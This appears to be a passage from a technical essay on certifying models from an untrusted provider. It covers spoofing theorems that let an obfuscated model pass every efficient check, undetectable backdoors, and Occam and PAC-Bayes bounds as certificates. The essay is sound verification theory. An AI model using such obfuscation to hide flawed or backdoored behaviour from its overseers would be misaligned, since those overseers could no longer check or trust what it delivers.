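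ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict these estimates are with an example. Suppose someone tries a hundred of a network's 2ⁿ possible inputs and it returns 1 on all of them, and all that is known about its structure is a rough argument that its average output is 0. A statistician who had drawn the inputs at random would estimate the average at 1. ARC's estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred observed answers and leaves its estimate for the other inputs at 0. Arthur needs the same caution about M's correct answers on S. By 2025, ARC had methods for networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve, and partial results for networks in which only the second of two layers was trained, but neither tests the approach against a provider who wants to deceive.

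ARC's estimators also need a description of the inputs and a function that scores the outputs. ARC mainly wants to estimate how often a model would produce a catastrophic output, and it assumes that a separate detector can recognize one. Arthur has no such detector for a wrong forecast of next quarter's returns. ARC accepts that properties of real data have to be estimated from samples, and considers this safe because nature, unlike a model's weights, has not been optimized to fool anyone. Arthur could likewise use S to estimate what new inputs look like. But to score M's answers, he would also have to estimate the correct labels from S, so he would again be judging M by its agreement with a model of his own.

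Arthur would also have no reason to trust an explanation of the network's structure if Merlin supplied it. In ARC's plan, a second algorithm builds this explanation during training, and the estimator is allowed to trust it without checking. Arthur could try to work out an explanation from the finished weights, but ARC expects this to be hopeless in the worst case, because someone could scramble a network so thoroughly that its weights reveal nothing beyond its answers. ARC would avoid this by watching the network being trained, which Merlin does not allow.

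## When inspecting the code must fail: spoofing theorems

If Merlin scrambles a program thoroughly enough, Arthur may learn nothing useful from reading it. Moitra and colleagues proved two theorems showing that this can happen. In the cases they construct, Merlin delivers either a nearly perfect model or one that does no better than random guessing on new data, and no test that runs fast enough can tell Arthur which he has, even if it uses all of M's code and all of S.

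Here Arthur has the information he needs and lacks only the time to use it. The limit that Gastpar and colleagues proved is different. In their examples, S and M do not contain the information he needs, so a faster computer would not help him.

### Strong and weak spoofing

In this theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of its input. Labels are 0 or 1. Merlin has an efficient procedure that turns a dataset S, drawn from D, into an efficient program M. Moitra and colleagues say that the procedure strongly spoofs the true labelling if it meets four conditions:

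1. M labels every example in S correctly.
2. With probability 1/2, M's accuracy on D is 100%.
3. With probability 1/2, M's accuracy on D is exactly 50%.
4. No efficient algorithm that receives S and the code of M can determine which of the two accuracies M has, with a probability of being right above 2/3.

Arthur would be right half the time by guessing. A test that accepted perfect models at least two-thirds of the time and useless ones less than a third of the time would violate the fourth condition.

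Weak spoofing limits Arthur's running time to a fixed polynomial. A procedure c-weakly spoofs the labelling if no algorithm that runs in O(nᶜ) steps can tell the two kinds of model apart, where n is the length of an input in bits. Merlin's procedure must still be efficient, but it may take more than nᶜ steps. The accuracies and probabilities only have to approach their required values as n grows, and each of Arthur's algorithms only has to fail for infinitely many n and may work for other n.

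The first theorem is that strong spoofing is possible if two cryptographic tools exist, called indistinguishability obfuscation and unique signatures. It covers datasets of any polynomial size, so Arthur cannot prevent spoofing by requiring ten times as many examples. The second theorem is that c-weak spoofing is possible for every c, without any unproven assumption.

### Inputs that Arthur can recognise but not produce

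Arthur could expose a model that is right half the time by testing it on a few fresh samples, so the first construction has to prevent him from generating any. It uses inputs that are easy to check but hard to produce. Moitra and colleagues have in mind natural images, which people can recognise but cannot easily sample from the right distribution. Their proof uses digital signatures to get the same property.

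In a signature scheme, whoever holds the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after obtaining signatures for many other messages of their choice. In a unique signature scheme, each message also has exactly one valid signature.

Each valid input begins with a random string of, say, 100 bits, followed by the public key, 10,000 hash functions and 10,000 signatures. Each hash function computes a summary of the string, and each bit of the summary is the parity of a randomly chosen set of the string's bits. There are 100 hash functions for each summary length from 1 to 100 bits. Each signature covers one summary and the identity of the hash function that produced it. The public key and the hash functions are the same in every input.

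Arthur checks an input by recomputing the summaries and verifying the signatures. He would need the secret key to produce a new input, because he would have to sign the summaries of a new string. Neither he nor Merlin has this key. Merlin builds M from S and public information, so he knows nothing about D that Arthur does not.

The correct label of every valid input is 1, and Arthur may know this. But the only valid inputs he has are those in S, and M labels all of those correctly.

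### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Obfuscating a program means replacing it with one that does the same thing but is hard to understand. Ideally, the new code would reveal only what one could learn by running it, so Arthur would again have only black-box access. But Moitra and colleagues cite a proof that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. The obfuscated program must give the same outputs as the original and be at most polynomially slower. In addition, suppose two programs have the same length and, on every input, give the same output in the same number of steps. If one of them is obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can tell which one it was with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The slides for *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants*, by Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, give a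 simple example. One program computes x² − y² and another computes (x + y)(x − y). These expressions are equal, so the obfuscated programs should look alike.

Merlin's good program, G, returns 1 for every valid input. His bad program, B, returns 1 for half of the valid inputs, including all those in S, and 0 for the rest. Both return "null" for invalid inputs. Merlin pads the programs to the same length and makes them take equally long, so size and speed do not distinguish them. He then tosses a coin, obfuscates G or B, and delivers the result. Because G and B differ on half of all valid inputs, obfuscation alone does not guarantee that they look alike, and the rest of the proof depends on the signatures.

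### Why a working test would forge signatures

Suppose S has 1,000 examples. The proof then uses the 100 hash functions with 12-bit summaries, which can take 4,096 values. For any one hash function, the examples in S produce at most 1,000 of these values, so at least three-quarters of the 4,096 never occur.

Take the first of these hash functions and a value h that does not occur in S. Let G′ be a program that works like G but returns "null" for every input whose summary is h, so G and G′ agree on S. Suppose Arthur had a test that accepted obfuscated versions of G noticeably more often than obfuscated versions of G′.

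Every valid input with summary h contains the same signature, σ, because the signature for h is unique. Nobody has published σ, since no example in S has this summary. For each position j, a forger can write a third program, Gⱼ. When an input has summary h, Gⱼ reads the jth bit of the signature inside that input. If the bit is 1, Gⱼ returns the same output as G, and if the bit is 0, it returns "null" like G′. The forger does not need to know σ to write this program, because any valid input with summary h contains it.

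If the jth bit of σ is 1, Gⱼ gives the same output as G on every input, so Arthur's test must accept obfuscated versions of the two about equally often. If the bit is 0, the same is true of Gⱼ and G′. The forger can therefore find the bit by obfuscating Gⱼ many times with fresh randomness, running the test on each version and checking whether the acceptance rate matches the rate for G or for G′. Repeating this for every position gives the forger all of σ, a valid signature that the key holder never issued. The signature scheme is supposed to make this infeasible, so Arthur's test cannot exist.

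Uniqueness is essential here. If h had several valid signatures, different inputs might contain different ones, and Gⱼ might match neither G nor G′.

The proof repeats this change for every hash value that no string in S has, under each of the 100 hash functions, which takes at most 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 steps. The final program returns 1 only for inputs whose hash value under each function matches that of some string in S. A given string outside S has such a match under one function with probability below 1/4, and under all 100 with probability below 4⁻¹⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ strings, so the chance that any string outside S matches under all 100 is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. The final program therefore almost certainly returns 1 on S and "null" everywhere else.

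The same steps turn B into a program that also returns 1 on S and "null" everywhere else. The two final programs compute the same function, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. This completes a chain from G to B in which no efficient test can detect any single step.

Small differences could add up over so many steps only if at least one were large enough for a forger to find. If a test accepted G two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time, the difference of 1/3 would be spread over at most 819,200 steps, apart from a negligible amount where the two halves meet. At least one step would then have to change the acceptance rate by about one in 2.5 million. A forger could find that step by running the test a number of times that is polynomial in n, though enormous in this example.

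### How secure the assumptions are

Moitra and colleagues explain why the first theorem needs some unproven assumption. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Arthur could find M's accuracy within this memory limit by going through every string of n bits, running M on each valid one and counting the correct answers. This takes exponential time but little memory, since he can reuse the same space for each string. If P = PSPACE, some other algorithm would find the accuracy in polynomial time, and Arthur could tell G from B. A proof of strong spoofing without assumptions would therefore also prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

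For this particular construction, P = NP would be enough to help Arthur. He would only have to ask whether M fails to return 1 on some valid input. Such an input would be a certificate, since he could check its signatures and run M on it. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that it is still unknown whether P equals NP.

Cryptographers have proposed several ways to build an indistinguishability obfuscator and have broken some of them. Moitra and colleagues rely on a 2020 construction by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2020), it is secure if four problems are hard:

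- The first is a version of the Diffie-Hellman problem. In its basic form, an attacker sees gᵃ and gᵇ and has to compute gᵃᵇ. The version used here concerns groups with an extra operation called a pairing.
- Learning with errors means solving linear equations when every equation may be slightly off.
- Learning parity with noise means solving linear equations when a few of them are simply wrong.
- The last problem is to tell the output of a very simple pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one, from truly random bits.

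The 2024 paper by Ragavan and colleagues removed the need for the pseudorandom generator. Their construction assumes that one problem on pairing groups and two versions of learning parity with noise are hard. The unique signatures also need an assumption, and for these Moitra and colleagues cite a 2002 construction based on another version of the Diffie-Hellman problem.

Both obfuscators require subexponential hardness. Roughly, this means that breaking a key of length k takes more than 2^(k^ε) steps for some constant ε above zero, which may be small. That matters for judging a result from October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps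 in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, apart from a polynomial factor.

This is far too slow to refute subexponential hardness. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for a million variables is in the hundreds of thousands, while an assumption with ε = 1/2 puts the exponent for a million-bit key at only 1,000. Rewriting a cryptographic problem as 3-SAT usually also adds many variables. Computational Complexity gives this as the reason the algorithm brings nothing new for some other well-known NP problems, and adds that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps. An algorithm that fast would also break the obfuscation assumptions, because one can write the search for a key as a 3-SAT formula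 of polynomial size.

The refutation does have consequences for Diffie-Hellman. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms, recovering a from gᵃ, can solve the Diffie-Hellman problem. kjfriedo's short news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that researchers in Bochum built on the refutation to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves over b-bit prime fields in 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps. Earlier general methods took exponential time, about 2¹²⁸ operations for the widely used 256-bit curve P-256. Pairing groups also come from elliptic curves. But b/(log b)^(1/4) eventually exceeds b^ε for every ε below 1, so this attack does not refute subexponential hardness either.

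Its practical effect is unclear. Satoru Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, analyzed a later version of the attack in November 2026. For P-256, one step alone would take far more computation than the best older attack, so Kanno saw no reason to change the estimate of the curve's security. Days later, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident because earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curve that the agency still allows. Hurst thinks the public wording does not settle the question.

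Even if Valsorda is right, the theorem could still hold, because it concerns what happens as keys get longer. A break of 256-bit curves would refute its assumptions only if the attack stayed fast enough at every length. A large quantum computer would be more serious, since it could compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. Cryptographers have proposed obfuscators meant to resist quantum attacks, but these rely on newer assumptions, and the proof would also need a different kind of unique signature.

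If someone broke the signatures, Arthur could produce fresh inputs for this construction and test M in the ordinary way. This would not help him with share returns, because there he lacks the correct labels rather than the inputs.

### A theorem without cryptography

The second theorem assumes that Merlin has more computing time than Arthur, which is realistic when a large company sells to a small customer. It does not rely on obfuscation; M is a lookup table, and Arthur can read every entry.

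Suppose each input has 1,000 bits and S has 1,000 examples. In the simpler version of the construction, every 1,000-bit string is a valid input, and its label depends only on its first 19 bits. A table with 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries therefore covers every input, and S contains less than 0.2% of the entries. An honest Merlin works out the rule behind the labels and uses it to fill in the table. A dishonest Merlin copies the entries in S and fills in each of the others by coin toss, so his M is right on about half of new inputs.

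This resembles the coin-toss example in the previous section, except that the true labels follow a rule instead of being random. The rule takes so long to compute that no test within Arthur's time limit can distinguish the correct table from random bits, so he cannot notice when Merlin replaces most of its entries with coin tosses. This is closer to Arthur's problem than the first theorem is, because he can produce as many inputs as he likes but does not know their labels.

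To show that a suitable rule always exists, Moitra and colleagues use the permanent, a number computed from a square matrix. It resembles the determinant but adds all the products instead of subtracting some of them. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. An efficient method for computing permanents would also give an efficient way to count the inputs on which a given program returns 1. The proof covers both the case where such a method exists and the case where it doesn't.

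In the first case, permanents are easy to compute, so the construction can list all short programs and calculate the probability that each returns 1 within a time limit by counting the random choices that lead to that answer. It uses these probabilities to build a table of labels bit by bit, choosing each bit so that no listed program predicts the labels much better than a coin toss. A random key selects one of many such tables. The honest Merlin tries all the keys until he finds one that fits S.

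In the second case, permanents are hard to compute, and the construction looks for a matrix size that is just too large for Arthur. Starting with 1 × 1 matrices, it tries all short programs that run within Arthur's limit and checks their answers on random matrices. If one of them works, it increases the size by one and repeats the search. When none works, Merlin can still compute the permanent from permanents of matrices one size smaller. For example, for a 3 × 3 matrix, he multiplies each entry of the first row by the permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix and adds up the results.

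A test might still predict some digits of a permanent, so each label is the parity of many binary digits, each from a different permanent. If a test could predict each digit with 90% accuracy, independently of the others, it would get the parity of 20 digits right only 50.6% of the time. The proof uses a general theorem of this kind that does not assume independent predictions.

The result is unconditional and rules out a method that works for all input lengths, but it doesn't show that any particular test fails on data that could exist. If Arthur may take n² steps in the first case, the honest Merlin has to search up to n¹² keys, which is 10³⁶ for inputs of 1,000 bits. The list of short programs is an even bigger limitation, because in the current proof it includes only programs of at most ln ln n bits. For inputs of a billion bits, that is three bits. A test whose program is 100 bits long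 would not be on the list until n itself had about 10⁴³ digits.

### What Arthur could still do

The first theorem is also about an artificial distribution. In the example with 100 random bits, the hash functions alone take up about 50 million bits of every input. Company accounts and patient records do not contain thousands of unforgeable signatures. A test could therefore fail on this distribution and still work for the data Arthur cares about. Gastpar and colleagues similarly left open the possibility of measures that are tight for particular kinds of data.

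The theorem also depends on Arthur having no fresh inputs. If he got twenty new valid inputs, even without labels, he would know that M should return 1 for each, and the bad program would almost certainly fail. In a related result, cryptographers have constructed undetectable backdoors in models that pass fresh tests and misbehave only on inputs an attacker has altered.

The first theorem does rule out a general method for judging programs. Moitra and colleagues say they study spoofing partly because they want an efficiently computable function of a network's parameters that controls its error on new data. Under their assumptions, no such function can work for every network. A network can imitate any logic circuit, so Merlin could turn an obfuscated program into weights. Arthur could then compute spectral norms, sharpness or accuracy under counterfactual simulation, but none of these would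 reliably distinguish the obfuscated G from the obfuscated B. The theorem does not cover networks produced by ordinary training, which may be far easier to judge than networks built to deceive.

The theorem also relies on Merlin obfuscating both the good program and the bad one. It shows that Arthur cannot tell good from bad among such programs, but he could reject every program he cannot understand. This test would still be complete in this construction, because an honest Merlin can deliver the plain program "return 1", which is a perfect model. Arthur can see that it is perfect if he knows that every correct label is 1. Otherwise, the program's shortness may still be evidence in its favour, as the next section explains.

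Requiring a plain version could force Arthur to reject a good model, such as a large neural network, if Merlin knows no plain version of it. The requirement also doesn't help in the second theorem. The honest Merlin could hand over the key from which he computed the table, but Arthur would not have time to check the entries against it.

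## Short models as certificates of generalization

Unlike its obfuscated versions, the plain program "return 1" is far too short to contain a table of S. It could still match the labels by luck, but so few programs are that short that it is very unlikely any of them would fit a thousand examples and then do badly on new cases. The Occam bound turns this reasoning into a guarantee that holds however Merlin found the model, even if he has unlimited computing power and has read every example in S.

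### The bound and its proof

To measure a model's length, Arthur first fixes a code that gives each possible model its own string of bits. The model's description length is the length of its string. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no model's string is the beginning of another's. *Error Bounds in Countably Infinite Spaces* (Nowak and Haupt, 2004) gives an example of the ambiguity this prevents. If the symbols A, B, C and D have the codes 0, 010, 01 and 10, the string 010 could mean B, CA or AD. With the codes 0, 10, 110 and 1110, no string has more than one reading. A programming language becomes prefix-free if every program must end with a marker that appears nowhere else.

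A prefix-free code cannot have many short strings. Suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as 0s and 1s. The probability that the sequence begins with a particular string of k bits is 2^(−k). The sequence can begin with at most one model's string, because if it began with two, the shorter would be the beginning of the longer, which a prefix-free code doesn't allow. So the probabilities 2^(−k), summed over all models, come to at most 1, which is the Kraft inequality.

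Now take one model of k bits whose error rate on D is greater than ε. The chance that it labels m independent examples correctly is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Arthur decides how much risk δ he can accept in total, say 5%, and allots this model a share of δ × 2^(−k). Setting e^(−εm) equal to that share and solving for ε gives

ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A k-bit model with an error rate above ε has at most a δ × 2^(−k) chance of fitting all of S. By the Kraft inequality, these chances add up to at most δ over all models. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most ε, where ε is calculated using that model's own length k.

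Because the bound covers all models at once, Merlin gains nothing by searching. Hoeffding's inequality applied only if Merlin chose the model before seeing the sample. Here he may read S first and look for a short model that fits it and fails elsewhere, but with probability 95% no such model exists. He may also try a million models without telling Arthur. Chatterjee and Mishchenko worried that a finished model doesn't reveal the space Merlin searched, but this bound depends on the length of the model he delivers, not on that space.

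In the 20-bit example, where the correct label is the first bit and S has 1,000 examples, an honest Merlin can write "return x[0]". With an end marker, that is 12 characters, or 96 bits at 8 bits per character, and the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 7%, though the true rate is zero. Arthur can establish this bound without fresh samples and without knowing the rule beforehand.

The bound also correctly guarantees almost nothing about a rule picked from the million worthless ones that Merlin tried on 20 quarters of share prices. Picking one rule out of a million takes about 20 bits, so even if the rule has a perfect record over the 20 quarters, the bound on its error rate is (20 ln 2 + ln 20)/20, or 84%. How short a model has to be depends on how many examples it fits.

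The remaining 5% is the chance that S was an unlucky draw. Arthur can make this risk much smaller with little effect on the bound, which depends only on the risk's logarithm. But the 5% is a probability about drawing S, and S has already been drawn. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, warns that such a guarantee does not strictly give the probability that a particular chosen model is good. Concluding that the model is good takes a further step, such as Ronald Fisher's argument that either the model is about as good as the bound says or something exceptional happened when S was drawn, and that it is reasonable to rule out the exceptional.

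### Models that make some mistakes

Few honest models fit every example. For the others, Nowak and Haupt combine the same sharing-out of risk with Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on S + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The square root makes this version much looser. For 60,000 examples and a model of 8,000 bits, the added term is 21.5 percentage points, even if the model gets only one example wrong. Most of this comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for error rates near zero. Arthur can instead use the binomial distribution to calculate how likely a bad model is to make so few mistakes. This gives a bound of about 9.3% for an 8,000-bit model with 60 mistakes.

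Nowak and Haupt also show that leaving Merlin's choice of model type open increases the added term only a little. In their example, a classifier divides the possible inputs into b equal-sized bins and labels each one 0 or 1. The labels take b bits. If Arthur doesn't know b in advance, their code uses another b bits to state it, which increases the added term by a factor of at most about √2. With 500 bins and 60,000 examples, the term rises from 5.4 to 7.6 points. A shorter code states the number 500 in 17 bits, which reduces the term to 5.5 points.

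### The numbers for 60,000 digit images

For MNIST, m is 60,000. With δ at 5%, a model of 8,000 bits that labels every training image correctly has an error rate of at most

(8,000 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 60,000 = 9.2%.

Eight thousand bits is 1,000 characters of text, or about two short paragraphs. Lowering δ to one in a billion would raise the bound only from 9.25% to 9.28%.

The proof replaced (1 − ε)^m with the slightly larger e^(−εm). Without that step, the guarantee becomes

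accuracy on new cases ≥ 2^(−k/m) × δ^(1/m).

The second factor is practically 1 for MNIST, so the guaranteed accuracy depends on the number of bits per training example. The guaranteed accuracy is 50% at one bit per example and 25% at two.

| Model that fits all 60,000 images | Length in bits | Simple bound on error | Exact bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | 8,000 | 9.2% | 8.8% |
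| Table of the labels alone | 199,316 | over 100% | 90% |
| Table with a 32-bit fingerprint of each image | 2,160,000 | over 100% | 100% |
| Network with 335,114 weights of 8 bits | 2,680,912 | over 100% | 100% |

The second row is the shortest table Merlin can expect to find. A digit carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so 60,000 arbitrary labels need 199,316 bits even if he stores nothing about the images. In principle, he could do this by searching an agreed, endless list of random functions for one that gives the right labels. He would have to try around 10^60,000 functions, and writing down the position of the first success would take about 199,000 bits. For such a table, the exact bound guarantees 10% accuracy, the same as guessing.

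The bound gives no guarantee for the network either, although a network of this design can reach 98% accuracy on new images. (None of these networks fitted S perfectly, but allowing for mistakes only loosens the bound.) To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, Merlin would have to describe the network in about 8,650 bits, which means compressing the weights by a factor of 310. To guarantee at most 2%, he would have 1,727 bits, or 216 characters.

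### The code must not depend on S

The proof requires each model's length to be fixed before S is drawn, because the model's share of the risk depends on that length. If Merlin could propose the code after reading S, he could give his lookup table the one-bit string 0, start every other model's string with a 1, and claim an error rate of at most 0.006%. The code would be prefix-free and the arithmetic correct, but the table's true error rate would be about 90%.

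Sterkenburg discusses a similar trick, in which someone looks at the data first and then adds a perfectly fitting model to the list of candidates as a class of its own. The guarantee does not cover such a model, because nobody could have singled it out before the draw. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David to show that no model generalizes better just because its description is short, and that the bound holds only if the description language is chosen before the sample is drawn, or at least independently of it.

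Arthur would never accept a code from Merlin, but information about S can still get into the code because S is public. Popular machine-learning libraries can load MNIST with a single command. In a language that includes such a library, Merlin can use a few dozen characters to write a lookup table that loads the training data, returns the stored label if the image is there, and otherwise returns 0. At 500 bits, this program would appear to have an error rate of at most 0.6%. A nearest-neighbour program would be just as short and would get the same guarantee, though its true error rate on digits happens to be closer to that bound.

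Arthur can avoid this by running M on a machine with no stored files and no network connection, in a language published before S was collected. To choose the most convenient of 1,000 such languages after seeing S, he can add 10 bits to every program to identify the language. The bound then covers all 1,000 at once.

Pretrained models are harder to handle. Developers often start from a large public network and adjust it slightly for a new task, so Merlin might describe M as "that network, plus these 5,000 bits of changes". This is a legitimate code if the network is older than S. If it is newer, its developers may have trained it on S, and the 5,000 bits could then do little more than retrieve what the network has stored. Arthur usually can't check whether this happened. For a famous dataset like MNIST, he should assume that any recent network trained on material from the internet was also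 trained on the dataset.

### Finding a short model

The Occam bound is sound but far from complete. The random forest that got 95.58% of new MNIST images right has ten trees of about 14,000 nodes each. About half the nodes test a pixel, and just naming those pixels takes around 670,000 bits, more than three times as many as a table of the labels. Nearest neighbour, which is right more often on the two-class task, stores every training image. Arthur would have to reject both unless Merlin found a much shorter model that performed as well.

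Merlin also needs enough data. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi, 2003) states the perfect-fit bound the other way round, as the number of examples that suffices for a given error rate:

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ),

where |H| is the number of candidate models. For all models of 8,000 bits and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 555,000 examples. A rule as short as "return x[0]" needs about 700 examples for an error rate of 10%, and a company that reports quarterly would take 174 years to produce them. So the bound is of more use with large medical datasets than with one company's accounts. The examples must also be independent draws from D.

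No program can find the shortest description of every model. If one could, a short program could use it to find and run the first model whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. That short program would itself describe the model in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Arthur doesn't need the shortest description, only a program short enough for the bound. He counts the bits of the program Merlin delivers and runs it on S. Merlin does the searching and Arthur only checks, as Chatterjee and Mishchenko wanted from a certificate.

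Even within a limited class of models, finding the shortest one that fits can be infeasible. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, note that the problem is NP-hard for some kinds of logical formula, for example. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues introduced a way around this, which they called an Occam algorithm. It must run in polynomial time and return a model that fits the data, but the model may be longer than the shortest one. If the true rule takes ℓ bits, the algorithm may return up to

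ℓ^c × m^α bits, with c at least 1 and α below 1.

Since α is below 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the number of examples. If ℓ = 100, c = 1 and α = 1/2, a model is allowed up to about 24,500 bits with 60,000 examples, and the bound at that length is 28%. With a hundred times as many examples (6 million), the permitted length is only ten times greater, so the bound falls to 2.8%.

The language in which Merlin may write the model also matters. Suppose the true rule is an "or" of three terms, each requiring several conditions to hold together. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours, an NP-complete problem. But every such rule can also be written as an "and" of many small clauses, and an efficient algorithm finds a fitting rule of that form. Keinath-Esmail and Louis use this example to show that whether a rule can be learned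 efficiently may depend on the language used to state it. Arthur should therefore choose a rich language, even though some models will be longer in it.

Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt partly answered the question of how often an honest Merlin could succeed in 1990. They considered classes in which one can patch a rule with a list of exceptions and stay within the class. If any efficient algorithm can learn such a class, then so can an Occam algorithm, which learns a rule that is nearly right and then lists the training examples it gets wrong. On MNIST, an exception might take 36 bits, for a fingerprint and a digit, so 60 exceptions would add 2,160 bits to an 8,000-bit model and raise its bound from 9.2% to 11.7%. In Board and Pitt's version, the permitted length depended on δ. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that limitation. For these classes, an honest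 Merlin who can learn the rule can also deliver a model short enough to certify, provided S is large enough.

### Why this does not contradict the spoofing theorems

Moitra and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can separate all good programs from bad ones, yet the Occam bound certifies some programs by counting their bits. The two results are consistent because the programs in their construction are too long for the bound to certify. The plain program "return 1" takes 72 bits with its end marker, and with 1,000 examples the bound guarantees that its error is at most 5.3%. But before obfuscation, the construction pads the good and bad programs to the same length, which must be long enough for a program that contains all of S.

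The bad program could not have been short in any case. The exact form of the bound implies that, with 95% probability, no model shorter than 996 bits both fits 1,000 examples and is right only half the time on new ones.

Moitra and colleagues do not discuss description length, but their theorem implies that Arthur cannot count on shortening M himself, even when a program as short as "return 1" would do the same job. Merlin therefore has to deliver the short version. Suppose Arthur had an efficient method that could recover "return 1", or anything nearly as short, from the obfuscated good program. He could apply it to whatever Merlin delivered and accept M if a short equivalent came out. This would separate good programs from bad ones, which the theorem rules out.

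Their second theorem depends on a different obstacle. The honest Merlin's table of half a million labels does have a short description, which is a key and the procedure that turns the key into the table. But the procedure takes longer to run than Arthur has, so he can't check that it reproduces the labels in S and can't use the description as a certificate.

### Compressing neural networks

The bound would be much more useful if it covered neural networks. In 2020 Chatterjee and Mishchenko called estimates based on model complexity "typically vacuous" for modern networks, because these networks can fit arbitrary data. The bound is vacuous for their own network at 8 bits per weight, but it need not be for a network that Merlin has compressed, for instance by removing most of the weights and storing the rest at low precision. Researchers have since obtained informative bounds for some image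 classifiers and language models in this way.

A related family of results, called PAC-Bayes bounds, reduces the number of bits by allowing some vagueness. Before seeing S, Arthur fixes a probability distribution P over models, which does the work of the code. Merlin then delivers a distribution Q instead of a single model, and Arthur draws a model from Q whenever he needs an answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

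average error on new cases ≤ average error on S + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m).

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P. If Q puts all its probability on one model, and P gives that model probability 2^(−k), then KL(Q‖P) equals k ln 2 and the bound is almost the same as the one for a k-bit model that makes mistakes.

Merlin saves bits when the exact values of the weights don't matter. Chatterjee and Mishchenko's weights lie between −2 and 2 in steps of 1/64, so each weight has 256 possible values and takes 8 bits. Suppose P gives all these values equal probability, and M works about as well if a certain weight lies anywhere in an interval of width 1. Merlin then needs only 2 bits to specify which quarter of the range the weight is in, and he needs no bits for a weight that could have any value in the range.

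This makes precise the idea behind the sharpness measures, that a model is more trustworthy if small changes to its weights do little harm. Because P is fixed in advance, Merlin cannot improve his score by rescaling the layers, as he could with some of those measures. But a useful guarantee on MNIST requires no more than 8,650 bits, or 0.026 bits per weight, and even at 2 bits per weight the network would take 670,000 bits. Merlin can do better if P is centred on the random weights from which training starts. This is allowed because those weights do not depend on S, and it can help because many weights may move only slightly during training.

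Language models have far more training data per parameter. The earlier model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 64 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. If the tokens were independent examples, the added term in the bound for models with mistakes would be only 3.8 percentage points, even without compression. But neighbouring words are not independent. If Arthur instead counted each document as one example, and documents averaged 1,000 tokens, he would have 15 billion examples and the bound would exceed 100%. Merlin would have to compress the model about 150-fold to reduce the added term to 10 percentage points.

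### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

Blumer and colleagues wrote their 1987 paper, *Occam's Razor*, as if it showed why people should prefer simple hypotheses. Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, disputes this by proving a very similar theorem that, interpreted the same way, would justify preferring complex hypotheses. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee the bound gives.) As Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe the argument, the proof uses only the number of candidates, so an "anti-Occam" algorithm could choose from an equally small set of the most complex hypotheses available and need no more data.

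The statistician Cosma Shalizi had made the same point in a note, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible rules in order of length and considers only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p up to the number of examples. The rule for p = 7 is already about 2.3 million bits long. But for 60,000 examples there are only 6,057 such rules, so if one of them fits every example, its error rate is at most about 0.02% with 95% confidence. Shalizi concludes that the proof works because short rules are scarce, not because they are simple.

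This example has a partial answer, because "run rule number 7^(7^7)" is itself a short program in any general programming language. The rules look long in the original numbering, but a brief specification of the set also gives its members short descriptions. The answer does not work for Shalizi's other example, a set of rules picked at random. The code would then have to contain a list of the rules, and someone would have to draw up that list before seeing S.

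Keinath-Esmail and Louis object to Herrmann's algorithm on two grounds. First, if a hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions, there may be no most complex one. Second, a small set of candidates is useful only if it contains something close to the truth. An Occam algorithm can start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until it reaches the true rule, but an algorithm that starts from the complex end has no comparable starting point. If it considered every rule above some length, it would have to choose among almost all of the 2^(2^n) possible rules on n-bit inputs. For 20-bit inputs, singling out one of these takes about a million bits. In a later addition to the note, Shalizi doubts that the first objection is fair, because Herrmann's algorithms seem well defined once someone has fixed a way of describing hypotheses, and the original Occam algorithms depend on such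 a choice too.

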